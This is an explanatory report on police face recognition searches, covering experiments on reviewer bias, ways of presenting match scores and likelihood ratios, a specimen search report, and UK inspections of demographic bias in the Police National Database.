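These experiments don't justify removing the reviewer from police searches and letting the software decide. They used pairs of fairly clear photographs, half of which showed the same person, and the system could answer "different". In a police search without a threshold, someone or something still has to decide whether the right person is on the list.

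### Random scores and criminal records

Stewart and Kukucka (2025) simulated a police search more closely in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. They gave 149 Americans a picture of an armed robber and pictures of three candidates, supposedly from a face recognition search. The researchers had found the candidates' pictures online, and all three people were presumably innocent. The faces had "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, and the researchers varied at random which face received which score.

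| Score shown | Average similarity rating, from 1 to 7 | Share of the 110 people who picked someone |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Participants thought the same face looked more like the robber when it had a higher score, but the score had no detectable effect on whom they identified. With only 110 choices, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. If the true share of choices going to the face with the top score were 40%, for example, a result of 34.5% would not be surprising.

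The effect on similarity ratings is also less certain than it appears, because the face scored 98 always came first and the face scored 84 always came last. People may have rated the first face highest because of its position.

Most participants also failed the attention check. They had to say which of six statements about the candidates were true, and only 21 of the 149 (14%) made fewer than two mistakes. Random guessing would have given 11%. The researchers had planned to exclude everyone who failed but kept them all because so few had passed. They argue that inattention usually makes an effect look weaker. This is plausible for the similarity ratings, but it also means that the lack of an effect on identifications is weak evidence about reviewers who study the scores closely.

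In a second task, with a different robber, biographical details replaced the scores. One candidate supposedly had convictions for similar crimes, another had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and the third had served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the candidate with convictions, more than the third expected if the details made no difference. Some face recognition systems display such details beside the photograph. The robber and candidates in this task were Black and those in the score task were white, so the experiment can't show whether biographical details influence people more than scores do.

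This contextual bias also affects professionals. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2006 experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier conclusions after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

The most worrying result may be that 74% of participants in the score task identified an innocent man as the robber, even though the candidates did not look much like the robber and participants could answer "none of them".

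### Whether reviewers can catch the machine's errors

These results give little reason to expect an ordinary reviewer to catch most of a machine's errors. Passport staff picked many wrong people from lists in random order, and volunteers who saw a system's answer often accepted it when it was wrong. The errors that reach a reviewer may also be unusually hard to spot, because software that rejects poor matches passes on only the convincing ones. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) finds that reviewers' success varies with both the software and its settings. A force that changes either should therefore test its reviewers again.

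A more promising approach is for the reviewer to judge the faces before seeing the machine's answer, and for someone then to combine the two judgements. Carragher and Hancock describe earlier research in which a weighted average of independent human and machine judgements was more accurate than either alone. The machine's answer can't influence a reviewer who hasn't seen it, and a formula can weight the human and machine judgements by their past accuracy, which the participants in Carragher and Hancock's own experiments failed to do.

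Human review works best when people and machines make mistakes on different pairs of faces. Carragher and Hancock compared people's accuracy with a real algorithm's similarity scores and found only a weak relationship for pairs showing different people (a correlation of −0.27). The relationship was stronger for pairs showing the same person (0.56). People can therefore often tell apart two faces that the algorithm wrongly scores as similar, which suggests that reviewers could catch some false matches. But these pairs did not come from a search of millions of faces, which would produce closer lookalikes.

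A reviewer can't be fully independent in a police search, because the software has already chosen the faces, and even a reviewer who sees no scores knows that every candidate resembles the probe. The reviewer could still write down the probe's distinctive features before opening the list, so that the candidates' faces don't influence what the reviewer sees in a blurred picture. A similar influence arose with fingerprints in the Mayfield case, where an FBI examiner reinterpreted the trace after seeing Mayfield's print.

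The evidence that people follow the machine too readily is more direct than the evidence that having them judge before seeing its answer would solve the problem. But most of it comes from members of the public, and nobody in these experiments reviewed candidates for a real police investigation. Judging first is still worth adopting if reviewers record their initial answers, because it takes little effort and shows whether the machine's answer changed their minds. It won't make up for a reviewer's lack of skill. The specialists in the passport study scored about 20 percentage points higher than their colleagues, while changing the label from "different people" to "same person" raised the false positive rate in Howard's study by 8 points. These figures come from different tasks, but they suggest that choosing skilled reviewers matters at least as much as shielding them from the machine's answer.

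### Hiding scores and shuffling lists

Some fingerprint examiners have proposed hiding the scores and shuffling the candidate list before anyone compares the prints. Stewart and Kukucka recommend the same for face searches as the most cautious option. A reviewer then couldn't favour a candidate merely because the machine ranked it first or gave it a score of 98.

Shuffling the candidates and hiding their scores removes useful information. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, Cognitec's software almost always ranked the right person first if that person was in the gallery. With a list of 20, a reviewer who stops at the right person would usually need one comparison if the list is ranked, but an average of 10.5 if it is shuffled. The reviewer of a shuffled list would also look seriously at more innocent people, which creates more opportunities for a false identification. If the top candidate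 scores much higher than everyone else, hiding the scores removes a good reason to prefer that person.

When Dror and Wertheim shuffled the candidates in one experiment, the odds that an examiner would miss the true match rose by almost half. In another experiment, shuffling made no clear difference. These experiments did not test the proposal fairly, because the examiners did not know that the order had changed and still saw scores, which no longer belonged to the prints beside them. An examiner who knows that the order means nothing might look at every candidate with equal care. Dror and Wertheim consider it unclear whether shuffling would do more good than harm, since that depends on how useful an accurate ranking is.

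Stewart and Kukucka also suggest hiding the scores only until the reviewer has recorded a decision. The reviewer could then see the scores and change the answer, but the file would include both versions. A detective or defence lawyer could therefore still see an answer that the scores did not influence. The main drawback is that the review takes longer, especially if the list is long and the reviewer has to examine every face before seeing the ranking.

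A force could reduce that drawback by applying a threshold before shuffling, so that the reviewer sees three or four plausible candidates instead of 20, or none. This would sometimes exclude the right person, particularly if the probe is poor. To test whether the trade-off is worthwhile, the force could give its reviewers ranked, shuffled and shortened lists with known answers, and count how often they pick an innocent person and how often they miss the right one.

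## Experiments on how the strength of a match is expressed

Anyone who reads a search result has to judge how probable it is that two pictures show the same person. A laboratory could describe the same pair as a "match", a score of 0.62, "moderate support" or a likelihood ratio of 40, and readers may judge that probability quite differently depending on the description. The correct judgement is the posterior probability. Researchers have tested how close people come to it, or at least how their judgements change, when results are presented in different words, numbers and displays.

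### A score or a yes-or-no answer

*Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of showing people the software's result. Volunteers in London judged 160 pairs of faces. Only 16 pairs showed different people, to reflect border checks, where most travellers carry their own passport. The volunteers rated each pair from "definitely different" to "definitely same", first without help and then again after seeing the software's result. One group of 54 saw a similarity score between 0 and 1 and knew that anything above 0.5 counted as a match. The other group, of 56, saw only "match" or "mismatch".

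Both displays helped people tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs by about the same amount. But people who saw a yes-or-no answer were more inclined to say "same", so they made more mistakes on pairs that showed different people. People who saw a score became much more confident when it was far from the threshold and changed their confidence ratings little when it was close. Those who saw only an answer changed their ratings by a similar amount on every pair, which left them overconfident on the pairs that were hardest for the software.

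Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing users the score, which goes a little beyond their evidence. The software made no mistakes on these faces, so the experiment didn't test whether a score helps people notice a wrong answer. Participants also weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, which came from consecutive experiments. A further 111 people, who saw no software result, said "same" about as readily as the yes-or-no group. The score may therefore have reduced a bias that people already had, probably because nine pairs in ten matched. In a police search, by contrast, at most one candidate on a list of 20 is the right person.

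*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming in a face* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) used software that was wrong on about 7% of pairs. In one experiment, 75 people judged half the pairs with only the software's answer and half with a similarity percentage added. The percentage raised their accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and made them more certain. It did not help them reject the software's wrong answers, although the scores for those answers were mostly near the threshold and could have served as a warning.

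Kokje and colleagues think the result differed from Mueller's because users have to interpret a score that appears alone, whereas a score next to the word "match" looks like confirmation. This is plausible, though the two studies also used different faces and software. The "93% match" in Robert Dillon's case also combined a score with the word "match".

Telling people the software's overall accuracy may not help much either. In another of these experiments, 94 people used the same software, which was described as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. Their performance did not differ significantly between the three descriptions.

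People need the most help matching faces when the pictures are difficult. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025) reports that on harder tasks they become less accurate and less able to tell whether the software's suggestion is right.

### Holding back the machine's answer

Software can also show its answer later, or only on request. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) first had 80 people compare faces, showing them the software's answer only if they asked. They asked for it on 27% of pairs and usually followed it. In a second experiment, 77 people always saw the answer but had to ask for the similarity score. They asked more often when the answer was wrong (20% of pairs) than when it was right (12%), so they apparently had some sense of which answers were doubtful. Neither arrangement made people more accurate overall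 than showing them everything at once.

In a third experiment, 86 people judged each pair first and saw the software's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They changed their minds in 44% of these disagreements. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the software's 92.5%, but not significantly better than when they saw the answer from the start.

This arrangement missed the software's errors when the person had independently made the same mistake, because no disagreement prompted a second look. This happened on about a quarter of the pairs that the software got wrong, and a police force should expect this weakness too.

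In these experiments the software had an answer and withheld it. Researchers have much less often tested abstention, where the software has no answer to give. Salehi, Chiou and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Deferral in a Human-AI Joint Face-Matching Task*, studied how often a security-screening system should leave the decision to a person, and how this affects performance and trust. Someone at a checkpoint must then decide whether to let the traveller through, but a detective who learns that an image is too poor to search can look for other evidence instead.

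### How jurors weigh numbers and words

Jurors usually hear a conclusion in words or numbers and don't see the software's screen. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 papers in which researchers gave people likelihood ratios, mostly in written accounts of a case. For many of the experiments, it is possible to calculate the *effective likelihood ratio*, a person's posterior odds divided by their prior odds.

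Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20% chance that a fingerprint is the defendant's, which is odds of 1 to 4. After hearing the expert's evidence, she puts the chance at 67%, or odds of 2 to 1. Her odds have risen by a factor of 8, which is her effective likelihood ratio. If the expert had reported a ratio of 1,000, she should have reached odds of 250 to 1, or 99.6%.

People generally gave the evidence far less weight than Bayes' rule requires, whether the match was expressed as a likelihood ratio, as how rarely a random person would match, or in a phrase such as "extremely strong support". When the reported ratio was a million, the median increase in people's odds was often less than tenfold.

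Some of the shortfall may arise because many researchers asked for a probability from 0 to 100. A juror who starts at 50% and then writes 99% has an effective likelihood ratio of only 99, even if she understood a ratio of a million and rounded her answer. Thompson and Newman avoided this limit in a 2015 experiment by asking some people for odds, but those people still gave the evidence too little weight.

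Jurors may also have good reasons to discount an expert's testimony. If a juror thinks the laboratory has a one in 100 chance of wrongly reporting a match, perhaps because someone mixed up two samples, a likelihood ratio of a million falls to about 100. Participants in seven of the papers also answered questions about guilt, and a juror can accept that a fingerprint is the defendant's while doubting that he committed the crime.

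People may sort likelihood ratios into just two groups, low and high. In a 2023 experiment by Ribeiro and others, ratios of 5 and 55 produced about the same degree of belief. Ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000 produced a higher degree of belief, which was about the same for all three. Morrison and colleagues suggest that belief jumps at a ratio somewhere between 100 and 450, but nobody has tested this directly. If they are right, a laboratory that overstates a ratio of 50 as 500 will mislead jurors more than one that overstates 500 as 500,000.

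People's existing views of a forensic method also matter. *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* reports an experiment in which 897 mock jurors read about either a fingerprint or a new kind of voice comparison. The odds of a guilty verdict were about seven times as high with the fingerprint.

According to CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, some of these jurors read a categorical conclusion and others read a likelihood ratio, with or without an error rate. The researchers expected both the likelihood ratio and the error rate to lower the weight jurors gave the evidence. Verdicts can show whether jurors notice such information, but not whether they weigh the evidence correctly, because an invented case has no correct verdict.

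### Two ways to misread the evidence

A likelihood ratio of 4.5 is mild evidence against a defendant, and should raise a juror's belief in his guilt from 50% to 82%. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, tested how people react to such evidence when it is expressed in words and in numbers. According to *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from the National Association of Science Writers, mock jurors who read the number thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before, while those who read the verbal equivalent, "weak or limited" support, thought him less likely to be.

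The *weak evidence effect* occurs when people take mild support for one side as support for the other. One plausible explanation is that they interpret it as faint praise. An employer who reads in a reference that a candidate was "usually punctual" will probably think less of her, even though the statement is favourable. Similarly, jurors who expect a prosecution expert to bring strong evidence may take "weak support" as a point for the defence.

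The opposite danger is the *prosecutor's fallacy*, which is mistaking the likelihood ratio for the posterior odds. Someone who made this error in the café would be 98% sure the umbrella was Anna's, even on the day with five hundred customers, when the correct probability was 9%.

No format avoids both mistakes. The table combines three experiments from the review by Morrison and colleagues: Martire and others (2014), Thompson and Newman, and Bali and others (2021).

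| How the expert put it | Weak evidence effect (Martire) | Accepted at least one of two fallacious statements (Thompson and Newman) | Did not recognise a fallacious statement as wrong (Bali) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, such as "moderate support" | 64% | 26% | 84% |
| Words, with the whole verbal scale shown | 32% | not tested | not tested |
| Likelihood ratio as a number | 13% | 86% | 93% |
| Chance that a random person would match | not tested | 78% | 74% |

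The last two columns probably overstate how common the fallacy is. A hurried reader may agree that the defendant is 100 times more likely to be the source because that looks like the correct statement, which is that the DNA result is 100 times more probable if the sample came from the defendant than if it came from someone else.

When researchers instead calculated what people believed before and after the evidence, fewer people seemed to commit the fallacy. In a 2025 experiment by Thompson and others with videoed testimony, 17% of people who heard no explanation of likelihood ratios seemed to commit it, compared with 13% of those who heard one, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures exclude people who began at odds of 1 to 1, because the fallacy then gives the same answer as Bayes' rule. Only 3% of those who heard the explanation, and under 1% of the others, updated their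 beliefs by the right amount.

Morrison and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows the best way to present a likelihood ratio. None of the 17 papers tested the closest verbal equivalent, a sentence such as "the findings are much more probable if the two prints came from the same person". Phrases about "support" don't compare probabilities in this way.

### A specimen report for a face search

The specimen below is for a detective. It uses the earlier example of a million-person gallery, where the false match rate is one in a million and the software finds 90% of the people who are in the gallery. The details of the picture and the laboratory's tests are also invented.

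> **Result of face search: one candidate**
>
> *Result.* The search returned one person, A. This is an investigative lead and does not identify the man in the picture.
>
> *False candidates.* The gallery holds 1,000,000 people. A search like this returns one wrong person on average, whether or not the right person is in the gallery. A wrong person may also look very like the man in the picture.
>
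> *Strength of the evidence.* A score above our threshold is about 900,000 times more probable if two pictures show the same person than if they show different people. The search made a million comparisons, so A may still be the wrong man. The chance that A is the right man depends on how likely you thought it, before the search, that the man was in the gallery:
>
> - If you thought 10%, it is now 9%.
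> - If you thought 50%, it is now 45%.
> - If you thought 90%, it is now 81%.
>
> *Picture.* The face is 70 pixels wide and turned slightly to the left. We measured our error rates on similar stills, so they do not apply to edited pictures or photographs of a screen.
>
> *People tested.* We tested this version of the software on 5,000 adults and have no results for anyone under 18. Searches for men born in South Asia returned three wrong people on average. If the man is from this group, the 45% above becomes 21%.
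>
> *When we give no name.* We do not search for a face less than 50 pixels wide, and we do not return anyone who scores below our threshold. If a search returns nobody, the man may still be in the gallery, because the software misses one in ten people who are.
>
> *Next step.* We recommend looking for evidence that does not depend on A's face, such as where he was at the time.

The phrase "93% match" contains only a similarity score and a verdict. Even an expert can struggle to explain such a score. In an affidavit published by the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2019), an expert warns against reading 99% as the chance that the defendant is the person in the picture. The expert's own explanation, that the algorithm is 99% confident in the similarities, is almost as confusing.

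The specimen therefore leaves out the raw score, despite Mueller's advice to show it. Mueller's volunteers had learned what the scale and threshold meant, but a detective who receives an email usually hasn't. People shown random scores have also judged the same face to look more or less like a robber depending on the score. The laboratory should keep the score on file for the defence and anyone who checks the calculation.

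The specimen also does not use the usual verbal scale. On a scale based on European forensic guidance, a likelihood ratio between 10,000 and a million provides "very strong support". A ratio of 900,000 would be described that way, even though in the 50% case A is more likely than not to be the wrong man.

A search that returns nobody also needs careful explanation, because the software may have missed the man. If he had a 50% chance of being in the gallery, and the software misses one in ten people who are in it, an empty result lowers that chance to 9%. A detective could reasonably turn to other inquiries, but shouldn't tell a court that the search had ruled anyone out.

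### Which parts have experimental support

Evidence that a statement is true doesn't show that readers will use it correctly, so the table separates the two.

| Part of the specimen | Reason to include it | Experiments on readers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of false candidates | Follows from the false match rate and the size of the gallery | None of the experiments above tested it |
| Warning about lookalikes | Reviewers miss more wrong matches when the threshold is strict | Whether a warning helps is unknown |
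| Likelihood ratio | Follows from Bayes' rule | People give it too little weight or take it for the odds of identity |
| Chances for different starting beliefs | Follows from Bayes' rule | A similar chart did not reduce the prosecutor's fallacy |
| Limits of the picture | Tests show more errors with poor pictures | None of the experiments above tested it |
| People tested | Tests show different error rates between groups | None of the experiments above tested it |
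| When no name is given | Follows from the costs of a wrong identification | Little evidence, and none from police searches |

The warning about lookalikes has the most direct supporting evidence. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, 801 untrained people judged pairs of faces that commercial software had wrongly scored as matches. They caught fewer of these errors when the pairs had passed a stricter threshold.

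The list of starting beliefs is the part least certain to work. In an experiment by Nance and Morris, 8% of people who received a likelihood ratio appeared to commit the prosecutor's fallacy, as did 9% of those who also received a chart for converting prior probabilities into posterior ones. The specimen's list is shorter than that chart, with only three lines, and concerns the gallery rather than guilt. Those differences might help, but the wording has not been tested on detectives.

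The specimen could improve on "93% match" even if most detectives ignore the arithmetic. A detective who remembers only that such a search returns a wrong person on average should make an estimate closer to 45% than one who reads 93% as the chance that police have the right man.

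## Inspections and records of police face recognition in use

The best records of what detectives do with search results come from England and Wales. An official laboratory has tested the software, journalists have obtained internal police documents about its settings, and two public bodies have examined how forces use it.

### The Police National Database

The Police National Database combines local records from all 43 police forces in England and Wales with those of Scottish and Northern Irish police and several national agencies. It was set up after an inquiry into the 2002 murder of two schoolgirls. Police have been able to search it by face since 2013, and the Home Office upgraded the software in 2021. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test, police run about 25,000 searches a month on roughly 19 million *custody images*. These are photographs of people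 police have detained, including some, such as Alvi Choudhury, who were innocent.

The Home Office calls face recognition results "intelligence", which in British policing means roughly an investigative lead. It relies on checks by the operator and the investigator to protect people from the software's mistakes, and requires investigators to look for other evidence before acting on a match.

### The laboratory's results by ethnic group

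The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's test in the winter of 2023 and published the report in December 2025. At the setting police used, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches for people who were in the gallery.

For people who weren't in the gallery, the results varied greatly between groups. The table gives the false positive identification rates at a threshold of 0.80, which Quinn reports in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* and which also appear in a news story reposted by the AI Incident Database.

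| Person searched for, not in the gallery | Searches that returned somebody anyway |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

In 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the gallery, the software would return somebody about 99 times, while it would usually return nobody in all 1,000 such searches for white people. The people at risk are those whose custody images the software returns, and they will usually be Black women too.

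The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The whole test included 3,914 searches for people outside the gallery, and 0.04% of that is fewer than two, so the rate for white people depends on very few errors. The searches also used photographs of only 401 people, so a few faces that the software often confused could account for many of the false positives. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap as a whole. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between ethnic groups.

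The Home Office said the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances". These include any search at this setting for somebody who isn't in the gallery, and a detective can't know in advance whether the person is in it. The real gallery is also about 100 times as large as the laboratory's, so false positives may be more common in police use.

Part of the problem is the software's age. Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

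### How police raised the threshold and lowered it again

Police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reconstructs the events from documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces.

In September 2024 the chiefs learned from the laboratory's review that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" had "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month. The Home Office and the council have refused to say what threshold police now use.

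The police had a serious argument, because out of every 100 searches, 42 that would once have produced a potential match now produced none, and some of those matches would have pointed to a real offender. Face search had also cut the time to identify a suspect in South Wales from about 14 days to minutes, according to *Police use of facial recognition*. In Home Office tests, the 2021 upgrade had brought a seven-fold increase in correct matches. Because a trained operator and an investigator check every candidate, a wrong one need not harm anybody.

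Critics replied that convenience can't justify a known racial bias. Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". He added that wrong matches waste police time. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, said that if no individual had come to harm, this was "more by luck than design".

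The dispute depends on how many of the lost results were correct, but the reported figures count only potential matches. The laboratory's error rates don't settle it either. Suppose police raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, and 56% of searches returned a potential match at 0.80. The laboratory's rates then imply that about 55% of the people searched for were in the gallery. At 0.90 the software should still have found most of them, and about 51% of searches should have returned a potential match. Even if police had started from 0.70, the figure at 0.90 should have been about 32%, but it was 14%.

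Real searches therefore give very different results from laboratory searches. Detectives' pictures may be so poor that the right person often scores below the higher threshold, in which case the forces lost many good leads. Or most of the faces returned at the lower threshold may have been wrong, in which case the forces lost far fewer good leads than they thought.

Scottish records point towards the less flattering explanation. In 2023–24 Police Scotland ran 3,813 face searches on the same database and had evidence of only 57 positive matches or leads (1.5%), according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. If 56% of those searches returned a potential match, as in the police chiefs' council documents, fewer than 3% of the searches with a potential match produced a recorded lead. But Computer Weekly reports that outcome records were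 missing in Scotland, so the true number of leads was probably higher.

The council could have settled the question before reversing its decision. Officers could have checked a few hundred searches that returned a candidate only at the lower threshold and counted how many candidates were the right person, separately for each ethnic group. Without that count, the forces knew they were getting fewer names, but not how many of the missing names would have been correct.

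### The replacement algorithm

In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm and would begin operational tests early in 2026. The National Physical Laboratory had already tested the algorithm for its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025).

A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The department's own summary is narrower, describing an algorithm that police can use "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The old software also had a setting that greatly reduced the bias, but police abandoned it within weeks because it returned too few names. That could happen again unless somebody outside the forces knows which threshold they use and can object if they lower it.

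In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that, even with the new algorithm, the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

### What the police inspectorate found

The Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to inspect these searches after the laboratory's results came out. A year earlier, in 2025, the inspectorate had urged forces to make full use of face search before closing a case, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

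Use has since grown. Police ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them (about 216,000) returned at least one potential match for someone to check, according to inspectorate figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). That share is well above the 56% in the police chiefs' documents, but the two figures may not cover the same systems, so the increase doesn't show that police have lowered the threshold further.

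The inspectors' main finding was about the investigators who used the results of retrospective facial recognition (RFR), which searches stored images. Some "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Others did too little to corroborate a potential match before acting on it. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took "inappropriate investigative action".

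These findings weaken the police argument for the lower threshold, which depends on people catching the software's mistakes. An investigator who thinks the result is already evidence has little reason to look for mistakes, and even those who do look may miss them, as the Australian passport staff often did.

Inspectors also found that some users searched with blurred pictures or pictures showing several faces. Forces had kept custody images that they should have deleted, which put the people in them at risk of being wrongly matched. Police also didn't always log their searches. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, said that people could therefore become suspects without knowing why.

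Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the police chiefs' council, said police remained committed to using it responsibly and welcomed the inspectorate's recognition of its "exciting possibilities". The inspectors also called for a clearer legal framework, a week after the government announced new laws and an independent watchdog.

The inspectorate's words "some" and "a small number" can't be turned into an error rate. "Some" could mean that one investigator in 50 mistakes a lead for evidence, in which case a reminder and training may be enough, or that one in five does, in which case the system depends on a safeguard that is often missing.

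### The Information Commissioner's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has audited several forces for compliance with data protection law. Its audits were already under way when it learned of the bias in the Police National Database in late November 2025, about 14 months after the police chiefs did.

The first audit covered the South Wales and Gwent police forces, and the ICO (2025) published a summary of it that August. Computer Weekly reports that the summary listed each recommendation's priority and whether it concerned live or retrospective use, but gave no details of what the forces needed to fix. The police welcomed the audit and said face recognition had never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales.

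A later audit looked at retrospective searches in Leicestershire. Police in Essex paused live face recognition because of possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). This is a rare example of a force stopping its use of a system before anyone had shown that it had harmed a particular person.

In August 2026 the ICO summarised the audits. It found mixed compliance and called for clear senior oversight of the staff who use the technology, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that forces complied better in live use than in retrospective searches. One likely reason is that live use is more visible. Police have to put up signs, and journalists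 and campaigners come to watch, whereas a detective can run a retrospective search from a desk.

Compliance doesn't guarantee accurate results. A force could write every policy the law requires, train its staff and delete its old images, and still arrest the wrong person because the software found a close lookalike.

### Why London's live figures look so much better

Live face recognition has a far better published record. According to POST, the Metropolitan Police recorded 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 as true, and these led to 962 arrests. In a later pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, the force counted one false alert among almost half a million faces. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released its full evaluation.

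An alert is true if the person who set it off is the person it matched on the *watchlist*, the gallery that police compile for an operation. A true alert doesn't by itself justify an arrest. The officer must still establish reasonable grounds, according to *Police use of facial recognition*. Fewer than half of the true alerts led to an arrest.

These figures do not apply to searches of the Police National Database, because nearly everything that affects the error rate is different.

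| | Live cameras in London | Police National Database |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.6 on the NEC software's scale | Not disclosed; tested at 0.8 and other values on Cognitec's scale |
| Gallery | A watchlist for one operation | About 19 million custody images |
| Pictures | Passers-by, filmed by police cameras | Whatever a shop, phone or doorbell recorded |
| How an error comes to light | An officer speaks to the person within minutes | Often only after an arrest, if at all |

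The two thresholds are on different scales, and even within one system a small change in the threshold can matter. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the London software in 2023, it found only one false positive at 0.62 and none at 0.64, according to ID Tech.

The number of people in the gallery matters just as much. Suppose a system with a watchlist of 5,000 people gives one wrong alert for every 300,000 passers-by, roughly London's rate. Searching 19 million images for one face takes 3,800 times as many comparisons as checking one passer-by against that watchlist. At the same false match rate, about 1.3% of such searches would return a wrong person, before allowing for worse pictures. Official tests of live systems therefore cover a range of settings. For example, the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live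 facial recognition* describes tests at several thresholds and with watchlists of up to 180,000 people.

Live cameras also get better pictures, because police choose where to put them and can avoid bad light or steep angles. A detective with a still from a burglary has to work with that image, whatever its quality.

The share of true alerts also depends on how many wanted people walk past. If half as many had passed London's cameras, the same software would have given about half as many true alerts and still about ten wrong ones, so roughly one alert in 100 would have been wrong instead of one in 200. In November 2025, cameras in Holyhead scanned 2,038 faces from ten ferry sailings, with a threshold of 0.64 and a watchlist of 1,942, and gave no alerts, according to *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*. This result is almost no evidence of the software's accuracy, since even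 London's cameras gave only about one alert for every 1,500 faces.

False matches are easier to count when face recognition is used live, because officers can check the person's identity on the spot. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom London's cameras wrongly flagged, says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. The stop harmed him, but it also exposed the mistake right away. Nobody counts the missed matches, when wanted people walk past without setting off an alert.

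The Metropolitan Police has won a judicial review of its live facial recognition policy. The court found that the policy complies with human rights law and contains effective safeguards, according to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. The ruling concerns the rules for live cameras, so it does not support police searches of stored images, which work very differently.

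### American records

American police have no equivalent of the Police National Database inspection, and what is known about their use of face recognition comes from individual cities. New York's police ran about 26,000 face searches, roughly 8,700 of them (a third) without a supervisor's check, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). CaraComp sells face comparison software, so its account needs confirmation from the city's own records.

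If the figure is right, it gives the public more information than the British inspectors' "some investigators", because it measures how often a safeguard failed. It doesn't show how often the failure mattered, since a supervisor who had checked all 8,700 searches might have rejected hundreds of candidates or none. The other two thirds of searches may not be reliable either, because a supervisor who already knows the analyst's choice may simply agree with it.

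American and British records also cover different outcomes. Miami's 2,500 searches led to at least 186 arrests (about 7%), whereas Scotland's reviewers counted leads, which came from 1.5% of searches. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether Miami's detectives had better pictures, searched more selectively or were quicker to arrest people.

### What inspections miss

As of November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database, according to Wilding and Boffey. Choudhury's case became public within months of that assurance. A force can report such an arrest only if somebody realises that it was wrong, connects it with a face search and passes this on. Each step can fail, particularly if nobody logged the search.

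Arrest is the most visible harm from a false match, but police may also question a man at work or search his home and then lose interest in him. Nobody knows how often this happens. Inspectors who read case files can see whether an officer recorded further inquiries, but they usually can't tell whether the person in the file was the person in the picture. They also can't sample searches that police never recorded.

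Offenders whom the software missed are even harder to find, because a search that returns no match doesn't show why. The forces' complaint about the higher threshold amounted to a claim about these misses, which no inspection has measured.

A modest study could answer the most important question, which is how often police act against the wrong person after a search returns a potential match. Inspectors could draw 1,000 cases at random from the roughly 216,000 such searches in a year and follow each one to find out whether police acted against the person returned and whether that person was the right one. If police had acted against the wrong person in 5% of the cases, the sample would give the rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Some cases would remain unresolved, and inspectors would have to report those separately instead of counting them as correct.

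## Which safeguards have been shown to reduce errors

A random sample of police searches could also show whether a safeguard works. Suppose police act against the wrong person after 5% of the searches that return a potential match, and a new check halves that rate. A study of 900 such searches with the check and 900 without it would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the original rate were 0.5%, each group would need about 9,400 searches. That would be a lot of work, but British police run far more such searches every year.

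Nobody appears to have done this for any of the safeguards below, so the first group in the table is empty.

| What the evidence shows | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Fewer people wrongly arrested or convicted | None |
| An effect on an earlier step, such as an examiner's conclusion | Filler prints, blind verification |
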